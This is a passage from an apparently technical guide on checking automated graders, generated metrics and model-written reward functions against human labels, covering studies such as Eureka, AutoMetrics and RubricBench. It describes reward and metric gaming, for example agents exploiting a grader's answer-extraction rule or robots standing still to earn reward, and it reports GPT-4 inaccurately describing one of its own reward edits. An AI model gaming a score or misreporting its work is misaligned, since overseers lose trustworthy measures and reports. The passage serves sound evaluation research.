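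The labellers should work blind, seeing neither the grader's verdict nor which version of the prompt produced a reply. In *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026), a single annotator labelled 153 outputs from a data-analysis agent and could see the automated grades during a first pass through short excerpts. The grades had little room to sway the labels because each task had one correct number, but they could much more easily sway a judgement about whether a reply to an angry customer is good.

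People also need to see some outputs before they know what criteria they want. An early study of this problem, *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), reported on nine developers using EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and writes checks for them while the user marks outputs good or bad. The outputs were lists of entities that a model had extracted from tweets. Two participants first required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require this of only most entities. Other participants found kinds of bad output that none of their criteria covered.

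The study calls this criteria drift. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to discover what their criteria were. One participant twice marked down an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

A team can deal with some of this by treating the first 20 or so outputs as practice (one participant suggested that number). The labellers grade them, discuss their differences, write down the rules they agree on, and only then label the real sample. But *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests that criteria may never settle completely, because participants adapted theirs to the outputs they saw. A new prompt or model can therefore change the human standard along with the outputs. The team can detect such a change by mixing some old outputs into each new batch, since labellers whose standard has changed will grade the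 old outputs differently the second time.

### How far people agree with one another

At least two people should label the same outputs independently, and the team should measure how often they agree with each other before checking how often the grader agrees with them. If two careful people disagree on a fifth of the outputs, no grader can agree with both of them on that fifth.

German law exams are a demanding case because human graders disagree about them. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. For their own benchmark, Nagl and colleagues collected three blind reviews of each of 45 solutions. Each task's author also graded the solutions, but the agreement figures exclude those grades because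 the author knew the intended answer.

The three reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. The model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' mean. Converting the reviewers' range to an average distance from their mean makes the two figures roughly comparable. For three scores, that distance is between 1/3 and 4/9 of the range, which here is between 8.0 and 10.6 points. The judge was therefore about as far from the mean as a typical reviewer, or slightly further, though each reviewer had the advantage that their own score pulled the mean towards it.

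The judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. This doesn't show that the judge scored individual solutions accurately, because errors of ten points in opposite directions would cancel out. The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a solution should pass with a kappa of 0.60.

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. Their test compares the judge with each reviewer in turn and reports the share of reviewers it matches or beats, with 0.5 as the passing score. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on solutions people had written or co-written, but 0 on solutions written by models. Its correlation with the human scores also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64. The study had only five reviewers, each with 7 to 21 solutions, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. The 95% interval around the judge's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Still, the drop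 appeared with all six judges they tried, and it matters here because nearly everything a loop grades is model-written.

### Comparing the grader with people

False passes and false fails need separate counts, as the swapped grader in the first section showed. Zheng and Hsu give an example of how unequal the two can be. Their annotator found that 72 of the agent's 153 outputs agreed with the reference answer. The simplest grader took the last number in the output as the answer. It passed only 19 of the 72 correct outputs, a sensitivity of 26%, because the last number was often something else, such as the number of a suggested next step. A better grader searched the passage that shared the most words with the question, and passed 62 (86%). Having a model read the full text of each output that this second grader failed raised the count to 70 (97%).

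None of the three passed any of the 81 wrong outputs, but their true error rates could still be above zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of cases, here 3 / 81, or about 4%.

The agent was right 47% of the time, but the simplest grader would have given it a score of 12%. Optimising for this score could nearly quadruple it by teaching the agent to print its answer last, without making any more of its analyses correct. The second grader accepts up to three candidate numbers and compares the closest one with the reference, so an agent could learn to exploit it by offering three guesses. No false passes turned up in the sample, but the agent had not yet been optimised against this grader.

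The next step is to report sampling error. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the complaint grader, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. The left column shows what the intervals would be if the team had labelled only 50 replies and found the same proportions.

| | 50 labels (30 good, 20 bad) | 200 labels (120 good, 80 bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.89 |
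| Sensitivity, 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Specificity, 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.79 |

With fifty labels, a team can't distinguish a grader that catches six in seven bad replies from one that catches fewer than half. With 200 labels, the interval is roughly half as wide, but specificity is still uncertain by ten points either way because it is measured only on the 80 bad replies. A team whose outputs are mostly good should therefore look for extra bad ones to label, and weight them as described above.

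Splitting the replies into subgroups makes the shortage worse. Suppose 20 of the 200 replies answer complaints about billing, 8 of those are bad, and the grader catches 6. Its specificity on billing is 0.75, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.93. The breakdown is still useful because it can show where to collect more labels. In Zheng and Hsu's data, outputs for tasks about categories tended to have the right answer buried among other numbers, while outputs for tasks about continuous quantities more often gave a clean answer that didn't match the reference. The first problem requires a better grader, and the second may require a better agent or reference.

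Because human ratings cost money, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested a synthetic substitute. They had models damage reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention, and ranked metrics by how closely their scores followed the damage. They then compared this ranking with the one that human ratings gave. The correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.9 in some tests on Czech and Slovak question answering. On English news summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and prompt that did the damage, and on translation from English to Icelandic it ranged from 0.27 to 0.51. A team without human ratings cannot tell how well the substitute works on its own task, and Eigler and colleagues concede that a new task may still need a pilot round of them. The method also tests metrics only on errors that someone thought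 to include, while optimising against a metric tends to find errors that nobody anticipated.

### When the grader and the people disagree

So far, every disagreement has counted against the grader. In one of Zheng and Hsu's tasks, the reference answer was a p-value of 0.012 from a two-sided test, while the agent ran a one-sided test and reported 0.006. Comparing the answers shows that they differ, but not whether the agent made a mistake or a defensible choice that the question left open.

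Human-written tests have the same weakness on a larger scale, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench showed. Someone who checked a generated verifier against those tests would have counted an error each time the verifier was right and the test was wrong. Revising the verifier to agree with the tests in those cases would have made it worse.

Someone who has not labelled the output should therefore settle each disagreement. They should see the output, the written rules and the reasons for each verdict, but not which verdict came from the grader. If the output is code, they should run it on an input that would show which verdict is right. Besides "grader wrong" and "label wrong", they need options for tasks that allow both readings and outputs that don't contain enough evidence to decide. Tasks with two valid readings should be reworded or removed from the sample, because a verdict on them shows only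 which reading the grader chose.

Suppose this person finds that 10 of the 24 passing replies labelled bad were good, and that 2 of the 6 failing replies labelled good were bad. There are now 128 good replies, of which 124 pass, and 72 bad ones, of which 58 fail. Sensitivity rises to 0.97 and specificity to 0.81.

Those figures overstate the grader's accuracy. Changing a label on a disputed reply always turns a disagreement into an agreement, so a review limited to disputes can only make the grader look better. It also misses errors that the people and the grader share. The third person should therefore also read a random selection of the undisputed replies. If they read 38 of the 114 that everyone passed and found 2 bad ones, all 114 would contain about 6. Specificity would then be 58 / 78 = 0.74, which erases more than half of the apparent gain.

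### Metrics fitted to human labels

Human labels can also help build a grader, provided the team sets other labels aside to check it. AutoMetrics, which Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released in December 2025, works in four steps.

1. Generate. A model reads the task description and some human feedback, and writes 17 candidate metrics: 10 judge prompts with one criterion each, 5 with full rubrics, 1 built around graded examples, and 1 whose wording an optimiser has tuned. Each gets a card that describes its purpose and limits.
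2. Retrieve. The system adds a bank of 48 published metrics and searches all the cards for those that suit the task. It keeps 30.
3. Regress. It scores the labelled outputs with those 30 metrics and calculates how much weight each should have in predicting the human ratings. It keeps the five with the largest weights, recalculates, and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative.
4. Report. The user gets the metrics, their weights and their correlation with the human ratings.

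The third step uses partial least squares, because with 30 metrics and perhaps 25 labels, ordinary regression could fit the labels perfectly in infinitely many ways. Let X be a table with one row per output and one column per metric, each column rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let y be the human ratings. The method looks for weights w that solve

maximise cov(Xw, y)², with w of length 1

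and then predicts the ratings from the combined score Xw. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the ratings, so metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 get weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. This is stable with few labels, but it takes no account of overlap, and two metrics that measure the same thing both get their full weight.

Ryan and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is the share of output pairs that the metric and the people rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.38 means they agree on about 69% of pairs, ignoring ties. The table shows the results on fresh outputs, with 95% intervals over five runs. The rival is whichever alternative did best with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model.

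| Human judgement | Best rival | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of simplified sentences | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.321 ± 0.04 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.324 ± 0.01 |
| Approval of product descriptions | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.334 ± 0.06 |
| Acceptance of code edits | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.160 ± 0.00 |
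| Quality of travel plans | 0.353 ± 0.25 | 0.365 ± 0.08 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |

AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks with Qwen3-32B, but on four of them its interval overlaps the runner-up's, and on the fifth it leads by 0.007. Its main advantage is that no single rival did well on all five. The correlations are also modest. With a tau of 0.145, a metric puts a pair of code edits in the right order 57% of the time, which is weak guidance for a loop choosing between two versions.

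Performance levelled off at about 80 labels on the three datasets large enough to test this. With fewer labels, published metrics often matched the ratings by coincidence, and the generated metrics did better without them. On the travel plans, which had 37 training examples, the generated metrics reached 0.433 on the development examples by themselves and 0.329 when combined with the bank. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one model worked less well when another model ran them. A team that upgrades its judge model therefore needs to refit the metric and check it again.

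They then used the metrics as the optimisation signal for an airline service agent on τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. They split its 50 airline tasks into 25 for training and 25 for evaluation, ran the agent eight times on each training task, and used the benchmark's verdicts on these 200 attempts in place of human labels. AutoMetrics generated five metrics and dropped two because their weights were negative. The other three covered membership benefits, handing over to a human agent, and compliance with airline policy. GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts using feedback, then improved the agent's prompt over 2,000 attempts, once with these metrics and once with the benchmark's verdicts.

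The original agent solved 60% of the evaluation tasks. Optimising on the benchmark's verdicts raised this to 68% (± 11 points), and optimising on the generated metrics raised it to 72% (± 6). The gain from the generated metrics is statistically significant. The difference between the two optimised agents equals one task in 25, so the result is not evidence that generated metrics guide a loop better than true verdicts, but it does show that they can guide a short search without ruining it. The 200 labels carry less information than 200 independent ones would, because the eight attempts at each task have a lot in common. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some of their metrics picked up features of the 25 tasks rather than of good service.

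People often find it easier to say what was wrong with an attempt than to score it. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) starts from comments such as "the agent did not choose iPhone 14/15". One model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to what the agent did. Another groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge then rates every attempt on each metric as positive, negative or not applicable.

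The system checks its metrics with two measures. Coverage is the share of people's points that match a rating from the judge with the same sign. Redundancy is the share of the judge's ratings that match nothing a person mentioned. If a comment makes two points and the judge gives four ratings, one of which matches a point, coverage is 1/2 and redundancy is 3/4. The best sets of metrics covered 60% of people's points in simulated social conversations and 88% in two sets of web-browsing tasks. Their coverage was less than five percentage points lower on comments that weren't used to build them. High redundancy is harder to interpret, because people usually make only one or two points about an attempt and leave out many other things that are true.

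Reviewers who checked samples of the models' work fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behaviour and with 92% of the judge's ratings. However, they saw each rating before deciding whether they agreed, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling blind.

Zhu and colleagues also used the metrics to improve an agent that plays Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which players can rewrite the rules. Before each of three stages, people commented on 18 attempts, all from 6 of the 40 tasks. A model then revised the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the resulting metrics. Success across the 40 tasks improved by over 20%, although the model did not optimise for it directly. Success dipped in the third stage, when the agent began to overthink. A comparison with an optimiser that receives the same comments directly would show how much the metrics contribute.

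### Criteria written by models and by people

AutoMetrics and AutoLibra both start from human feedback. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics that models write without such feedback. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions for each instruction, without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the experts' rubric.

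| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven judges in this comparison, choices were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with the judges' own. Guessing would score 50%. Each judge followed the same procedure with both kinds of rubric, so the difference comes from the criteria. The selection of the pairs partly explains the size of the gap, because in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap is probably smaller on everyday outputs.

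One instruction, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric checked whether the answer pointed out the missing rate and requested it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked for the rate. Across five ways of generating rubrics, the models' criteria matched between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. A criterion that no expert wrote isn't necessarily wrong, but many minor criteria can together outweigh the most important one.

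Generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% with up to 32 samples, but reached 75% with two randomly chosen expert criteria per task and 85% with eight. This suggests that a team with little time could write the two or three most important criteria by hand before asking a model for the rest. The result is also relevant to the Veritas finding about overly strict verifiers, because an unnecessary requirement can make a grader reject good work, just as a guessed answer can.

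Even with expert criteria, about 15% of the choices were still wrong. *RubricBench* (Zhang et al.) describes a judge that noted both answers broke an essential requirement, then chose the one that met four criteria out of five. Making some criteria compulsory, so that failing one fails the output, would prevent that particular mistake.

### Correcting a reported rate

Once a team knows a grader's error rates, it can estimate the true share of good outputs from the reported one. Lee and colleagues do this by solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

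true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the complaint replies, this is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60, the same rate the people found. The formula is useful for replies that nobody has labelled. If the grader passes 690 of another 1,000 replies, the estimate is again 60%.

Its margin of error has to reflect the labelled sample as well as the new replies. With t for the true rate, a standard approximation is

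variance of t = [variance of reported rate + (1 − t)² × variance of specificity + t² × variance of sensitivity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

This gives an interval from 52% to 68% with 200 labels, and from 45% to 75% with 50. Running the grader on more replies shrinks only the first term. Even a million machine grades would leave an interval from 53% to 67%, so beyond a certain point only more human labels can narrow it much.

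The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same on the new replies as on the labelled ones, but optimisation undermines this assumption. Suppose that after a loop has rewritten the prompt, the grader passes 92% of replies and its sensitivity is still 0.95.

| Specificity on the new replies | Calculation | True share of good replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, as before | 0.62 / 0.65 | 95% |
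| 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 40% |

The dashboard shows 0.92 in all three cases, but the loop has nearly solved the problem in the first and has made the replies worse in the last, taking them below the 60% they started from.

Specificity can fall this far without any change to the grader. Specificity is an average over different kinds of bad reply, and the grader may catch nearly all of one kind and almost none of another. Suppose the 56 bad replies it caught were rude or confused, and the 24 it missed were polite but promised refunds the company doesn't give. A loop that discards whatever fails will remove the rude and confused replies and keep the false promises, so almost every remaining bad reply will soon be of the kind the grader misses.

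The formula also becomes less reliable as specificity falls. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates are unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. In the last row of the table it is 0.05, which multiplies any error by 20. If specificity were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the estimate would be 57% instead of 40%. The same paper advises against using one set of error rates for several models unless there is a reason to expect them to match. The same caution applies to using one set for a prompt before and after optimisation.

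People should therefore label a fresh random sample of the optimised replies, blind and under the same written rules, with some of the old replies mixed in. These labels estimate the share of good optimised replies directly, so they need no correction. If 80 of 200 optimised replies are good, the estimated share is 40%, with an interval from 33% to 47%, which is enough to rule out the success shown on the dashboard.

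Detecting a smaller change takes more labels. If people label 200 replies from each prompt and rate 60% of the old ones and 70% of the new ones good, the improvement of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 50 labels for each prompt, the margin is about 19 points, so the new prompt could be worse than the old one.

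## Reward functions written by models and by people

The team with the complaint replies needed fresh human labels because no simpler test could show whether the optimised replies were better. In robotics the result is often easier to check. A person can test whether a robot walked eight metres with one line of code, but writing the score that the robot learns from is hard. Robotics therefore shows clearly what happens when a model writes the training score and people check the outcome with a separate measure they wrote themselves.

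### Dense rewards and sparse success measures

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A reward function gives each moment of an attempt a number, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Suppose the success measure for a walking robot is 1 if it ends up at least 8 metres ahead after 20 seconds, and 0 otherwise. This measure is sparse. An untrained robot falls over, gets 0 on every attempt, and has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives partial credit at every step, and engineers call the addition of such terms reward shaping. A model might write this one:

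```
at each step (50 per second):
    track   = exp(-(speed - 0.5)^2)     # equals 1 at 0.5 m/s
    upright = 1 if the torso is level, else 0
    effort  = sum of squared changes in the motor commands
    reward  = track + 0.5 * upright - 0.01 * effort
```

A robot can score well on this code by standing still. At a speed of 0, the tracking term is exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78. The level torso adds 0.5 and the effort is 0, so the reward is 1.28 per step, or about 1,280 over the 1,000 steps. Suppose walking at exactly 0.5 m/s takes an effort of 30 per step. The walking robot then gets 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.20 per step, or 1,200. Training would favour standing, which scores 0 on the success measure. Multiplying the squared speed error by 10 would fix this, because the standing robot's reward would drop to 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58 per step. The two versions differ by one constant, and a reader could easily approve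 either.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every added shaping term gives the policy something more to exploit. Sparse rewards also leave room for strategies nobody prescribed. The survey's example is Move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

### Eureka's search for rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a poll in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Their system, Eureka, handed the trial and error to GPT-4. For each task in a simulator, it starts from a short description and a human-written success measure, and then runs this loop:

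1. GPT-4 reads the description and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available variables, such as joint angles. It doesn't see any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
3. The success measure scores each policy, and the system picks the reward behind the best one.
4. A script lists the values of each reward term and of the success measure at intervals during training. GPT-4 reads this list, which the paper calls reward reflection, and writes 16 new versions of the chosen reward.

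Five rounds and five independent runs allow up to 400 rewards per task. The inner optimisation trains each policy on a generated reward, and the outer one uses the human-written measure to select which reward to keep.

The reflection step matters because a reward's own value can be a poor measure of success. One simulated hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. Between the second checkpoint and the last, its average reward rose only from 0.31 to 0.32, while the number of targets it reached in a row rose from 0.83 to 8.83. For a running humanoid, the reward's speed term rose by 38% between the seventh and tenth checkpoints, while the success measure, which tracks forward speed, rose by only 4%. The term was an exponential of speed, so small gains in speed raised it by much more. When GPT-4 received the success measure without the separate reward terms, the average score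 on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

GPT-4 did not always explain its edits accurately. After the run with the hand, it added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The formula subtracts almost 1 just above a limit of 5, but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so it barely penalizes the fastest spins. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though each figure comes from a single training run.

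Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's final rewards with the benchmark designers' own on 29 tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks. The paper's abstract describes this result, 24 of 29 tasks or 83%, as outperforming human experts. The average improvement was 52%, with each task's score capped so that a few huge gains could not dominate the average.

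The comparison was biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose among hundreds of candidates using the same measure later used to evaluate it, and the human rewards had no such search in the experiment. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, so one lucky training run can't explain Eureka's lead. Part of the lead may still come from the amount of search rather than from skill at writing rewards.

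### How little the rewards resembled the human ones

To find out whether GPT-4 was just rewriting familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues compared Eureka rewards with human ones on the nine IsaacGym tasks. They calculated both rewards at every step of training runs that used Eureka rewards, then measured the Pearson correlation between the two. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and still led to better policies. The correlations tended to be lower on harder tasks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to human rewards being further from optimal on those tasks.

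In a few cases the correlation was negative. The paper reports scores on a scale that subtracts the result of training directly on the success measure:

normalised score = (Eureka − direct) / |human − direct|

If direct training scores 2, the human reward 6 and Eureka 8, Eureka's normalised score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5. The human reward's normalised score is always 1. One reward for the object-turning hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and a normalised score of 1.45. A reward for a robot arm that opens a drawer had a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of 11.98.

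The drawer reward gives at most 1 point for each of two terms about the position of the gripper, plus exp(20 × opening). The success measure requires an opening of more than 0.39, where the exponential is about 2,440 and far outweighs the other two terms. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so such a steep term can lower it even if two rewards agree on which moments are better. The correlation can't be negative, however, unless the two rewards rank some moments in opposite orders.

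The model-written reward for the hand looks like a mistake, and a reviewer would have had good reason to reject it, yet it trained a better policy than the human-written reward did. It scores rotation using a number that is 1 or −1 when the object's orientation matches the target, and 0 when the object is half a turn away. A match at −1 scores 1.65, but a match at 1 scores only 1, the same as a half-turn error. The reward may have worked because the formula still peaks at the two exact matches, so most small improvements lead towards one of them.

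### Different from the human reward, or worse than it

In the complaint example, a disagreement between the grader and the people counted against the grader unless someone showed that the label was wrong. A low correlation between a model-written reward and a human-written one doesn't count against the model's reward in the same way. The human reward is only a tool for producing good policies, and a very different reward can produce better ones. Ma and colleagues state the goal as finding the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces and F is the success measure, so resemblance to the human reward isn't part of the goal.

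The difference from the human reward was harmless because Eureka used F to choose among the candidates. Suppose 4 of 16 generated rewards teach a robot to walk, and the other 12 teach it to stand, lean or fall. Choosing the robot that covers the most distance will select one of the four. A random choice would do so a quarter of the time. Picking the policy with the highest reward could be worse, since each reward has its own scale and a robot that only stands may get nearly full marks on its own reward. Choosing the reward most like the human one would have ruled out the drawer reward that scored 11.98.

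Eureka selects rewards by F, so any flaw in F also affects which reward wins. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human rewards, and it improved on them in every task they tried. In one task, two hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, and success rose from 11% to 91% after one round. But the success measure for this task checks only that the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, in the simulator's units, so a policy that held the kettle level beside the bucket would pass. The 91% is therefore strong evidence that the new reward taught the hands to bring the kettle to the bucket, but weaker evidence that they poured the water.

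Ma and colleagues suggested, based on the same experiment, that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. If so, a person could list the variables and let a model write the formula, as long as a trustworthy measure of success is used to choose between the results.

### Selecting on walking and testing on jumping

Eureka had a success measure for every task it searched on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether selecting agents on one task could produce agents that write good rewards for another. The system improves an agent by editing its code, including the code that proposes the edits, but it can't change the evaluator. In one experiment, the agent wrote rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, and its score depended on how closely the trained robot followed a target walking speed. In the final test, the selected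 agents wrote rewards for raising the robot's torso as high as possible, a task not used in selection.

An obvious reward for this task is the height of the torso, which is also the success measure. Training on it always produced a robot that stood as tall as it could. Jumping gets the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which lowers the reward. The table gives median test scores over five runs, except for the first two rows, which are fixed starting points.

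| Source of the reward | Test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height itself | 0.348 | |
| Agent before any improvement | 0.060 | |
| Full system | 0.372 | 0.355 to 0.436 |
| Earlier system, with instructions that people adapted to the task | 0.348 | 0.305 to 0.385 |
| Full system, but unable to improve how it proposes edits | 0.213 | 0.180 to 0.348 |
| Full system, but without an archive of earlier versions | 0.116 | 0 to 0.348 |

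Training on the generated rewards led to higher torsos than training on torso height, the success measure, so a reward can differ from the success measure and still do better on it. The lead is only about 7%, and the full system's advantage over the earlier, adapted system isn't statistically significant. The robots' behaviour differed more than the scores did. The full system's rewards almost always produced jumping, while the adapted system's often produced standing. *Hyperagents* covers only one pair of tasks on one robot, although *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a similar test with a different search method. In that test, jumping appeared in three of five runs with a fixed walking task and in all five when obstacles made the walking harder.

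Before any improvement, the agent usually wrote reward functions that either didn't compile, often because they used variables the simulator doesn't have, or trained no useful policy. In response, the system added a list of permitted variables to the agent's prompt. A later edit made the warning stricter and banned code that checks whether a missing variable exists and then uses it anyway.

Failures like these are easy to notice, because a reward that doesn't compile produces no policy. A reward that teaches a robot to stand instead of jump is harder to catch, because it compiles and rises as the robot learns. Even the robot's score of 0.348 on the success measure looks reasonable until it is compared with the score of a robot that jumped. In all these cases, the reward taught too little. They don't show how often a policy exploits a generated reward, scoring well on it while failing at the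 task. Zhang and colleagues warn that hiding the test tasks doesn't rule out such exploitation of the training score.

### When no success measure exists

Some goals, such as running naturally, are difficult to write as a formula. For this goal, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comments in everyday language. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round for a simulated humanoid, and the person described what to correct. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of the resulting runner and the best runner from the original search, which had selected for speed. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was slightly slower.

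The original search did well on its success measure, but people still liked the result less. The human-written measure was incomplete, and the person's comments supplied what it left out. However, the evidence comes from videos of a single task, which can show whether a gait looks stable but not whether it would wear out a real robot's motors.

Removing both the person and the success measure is riskier. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly produced outputs for another model to judge. The judge's score could keep rising while the true quality of the outputs fell. Although the experiment involved language-model outputs, a robot that learned to stand still under the reward at the start of this section would also show a rising score.

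Outside judgement can also be used before the search, as when Ryan and colleagues fitted their airline metrics to the benchmark's results. Similarly, in *Hyperagents*, a measured task shaped the reward writer before it moved to a new task. Neither experiment shows that a generated score can work without any outside judgement.

A team that can't measure its whole objective can often measure part of it, such as the distance a robot covers, and keep that measure separate from the reward. The team can also have a model write several rewards independently and score each trained policy on all of them. In the walking example, the standing robot gets 1.28 per step from the original reward and 0.58 from the corrected one, while the walking robot gets 1.20 from both. Disagreements like this help the team choose which videos to watch, though they don't prove which reward is better.

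## Why scores on training and test data separate

A team can't tell from a rising training score alone whether its robot has learned to walk or to stand still. The team also needs scores on new examples and scores from people to work out how much of the problem comes from the training examples and how much from the metric.

### Splitting the gap

Take an invented loop that improves a support chatbot. By the generated metric, its final version scores 0.92 on the search set and 0.88 on the test set. People who label the same test outputs find that only 61% of them are good. The total gap is the difference between the score the team watched during the run and the score it cares about:

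total gap = generated metric on search set − human reference on test set = 0.92 − 0.61 = 0.31

The generated metric's score on the test set divides this into two parts:

0.31 = (0.92 − 0.88) + (0.88 − 0.61) = 0.04 + 0.27

The data gap is 0.04 and the metric gap is 0.27. A team that scored the test set only with the generated metric would see the score fall from 0.92 to 0.88 and conclude that the gains had carried over to new examples. It would miss the metric gap, which is 87% of the total gap of 0.31. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the metric would misscore the added examples in the same way. Closing the metric gap takes a better metric, while a larger search set or a shorter search can reduce the data gap.

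Both the data gap and the metric gap have sampling error. With 200 examples in each set, the data gap has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so a gap of 0.04 could be due to chance. The metric gap is more certain because both of its scores come from the same outputs. If every disagreement is an output that the metric passes and people fail, the interval for the metric gap is about 0.21 to 0.33.

A team can also split the total using human labels on the search set. If people rated 66% of the search outputs good, the metric gap on that set would be 0.92 − 0.66 = 0.26, and the data gap in human ratings would be 0.66 − 0.61 = 0.05. The total is still 0.31, but the parts differ slightly between the two methods, so a team should state which one it used. A metric gap that is much larger on the search set than on the test set suggests that the loop has exploited the metric's mistakes on the search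 examples.

### What the curves look like

Final scores show how large each gap between training and test scores is, but rarely what caused it. Score curves over the whole run are better evidence of the cause, and a quick test can usually confirm a suspected one.

| Cause | Shape of the curves | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | The best search score creeps up while the test score stays flat | Score the winner on fresh examples and see whether it drops back to the level of its rivals |
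| Overfitting | The search score keeps rising while the same metric levels off or falls on the test set | Look for stored answers in the code, and change irrelevant details of the search examples |
| Bug in the evaluator | The score jumps in one step, often to a perfect value, and nothing beats it afterwards | Give the evaluator random or constant outputs |
| Drifting metric | The score moves when the metric changes, even for a program that hasn't changed | Rescore one saved program with every saved version of the metric |
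| Shift in conditions | A similar gap appears in every version from the first round | Score the unoptimised starting version on both sets |
| Exploited metric | The generated metric rises on both sets while the human reference stalls or falls | Have people label outputs from early and late versions, blind |

Selection noise and overfitting are easy to confuse because both widen the gap between training and test scores. Selection noise occurs when the winner is no worse than its rivals but scored higher on the search set by chance. In overfitting, the loop has made changes that improve results on the search examples but have no effect on others, or make them worse. Rerunning the winner on the same examples doesn't distinguish the two, because a program that always gives the same outputs will get the same score.

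A shift in conditions means the test examples differ in kind from the search examples, as when a team searches on complaints from June and tests on complaints from December. The team can detect this by scoring the starting version on both sets, because the loop has not yet fitted anything to either. If the starting prompt scores 0.65 on the June complaints and 0.58 on the December ones, then 0.07 of any later gap between the two scores was probably not caused by the optimisation.

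When the metric changes over time, as in the earlier example of the deleted tests, a rise or fall in score means little until the team has rescored the old versions with one fixed metric. The Atari experiments in the next section illustrate this.

### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a loop tries 100 prompts, none of which is any better than the others. Each would get 60% of all possible examples right, and the loop scores each one on 100 examples. The standard deviation of a single score is

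√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

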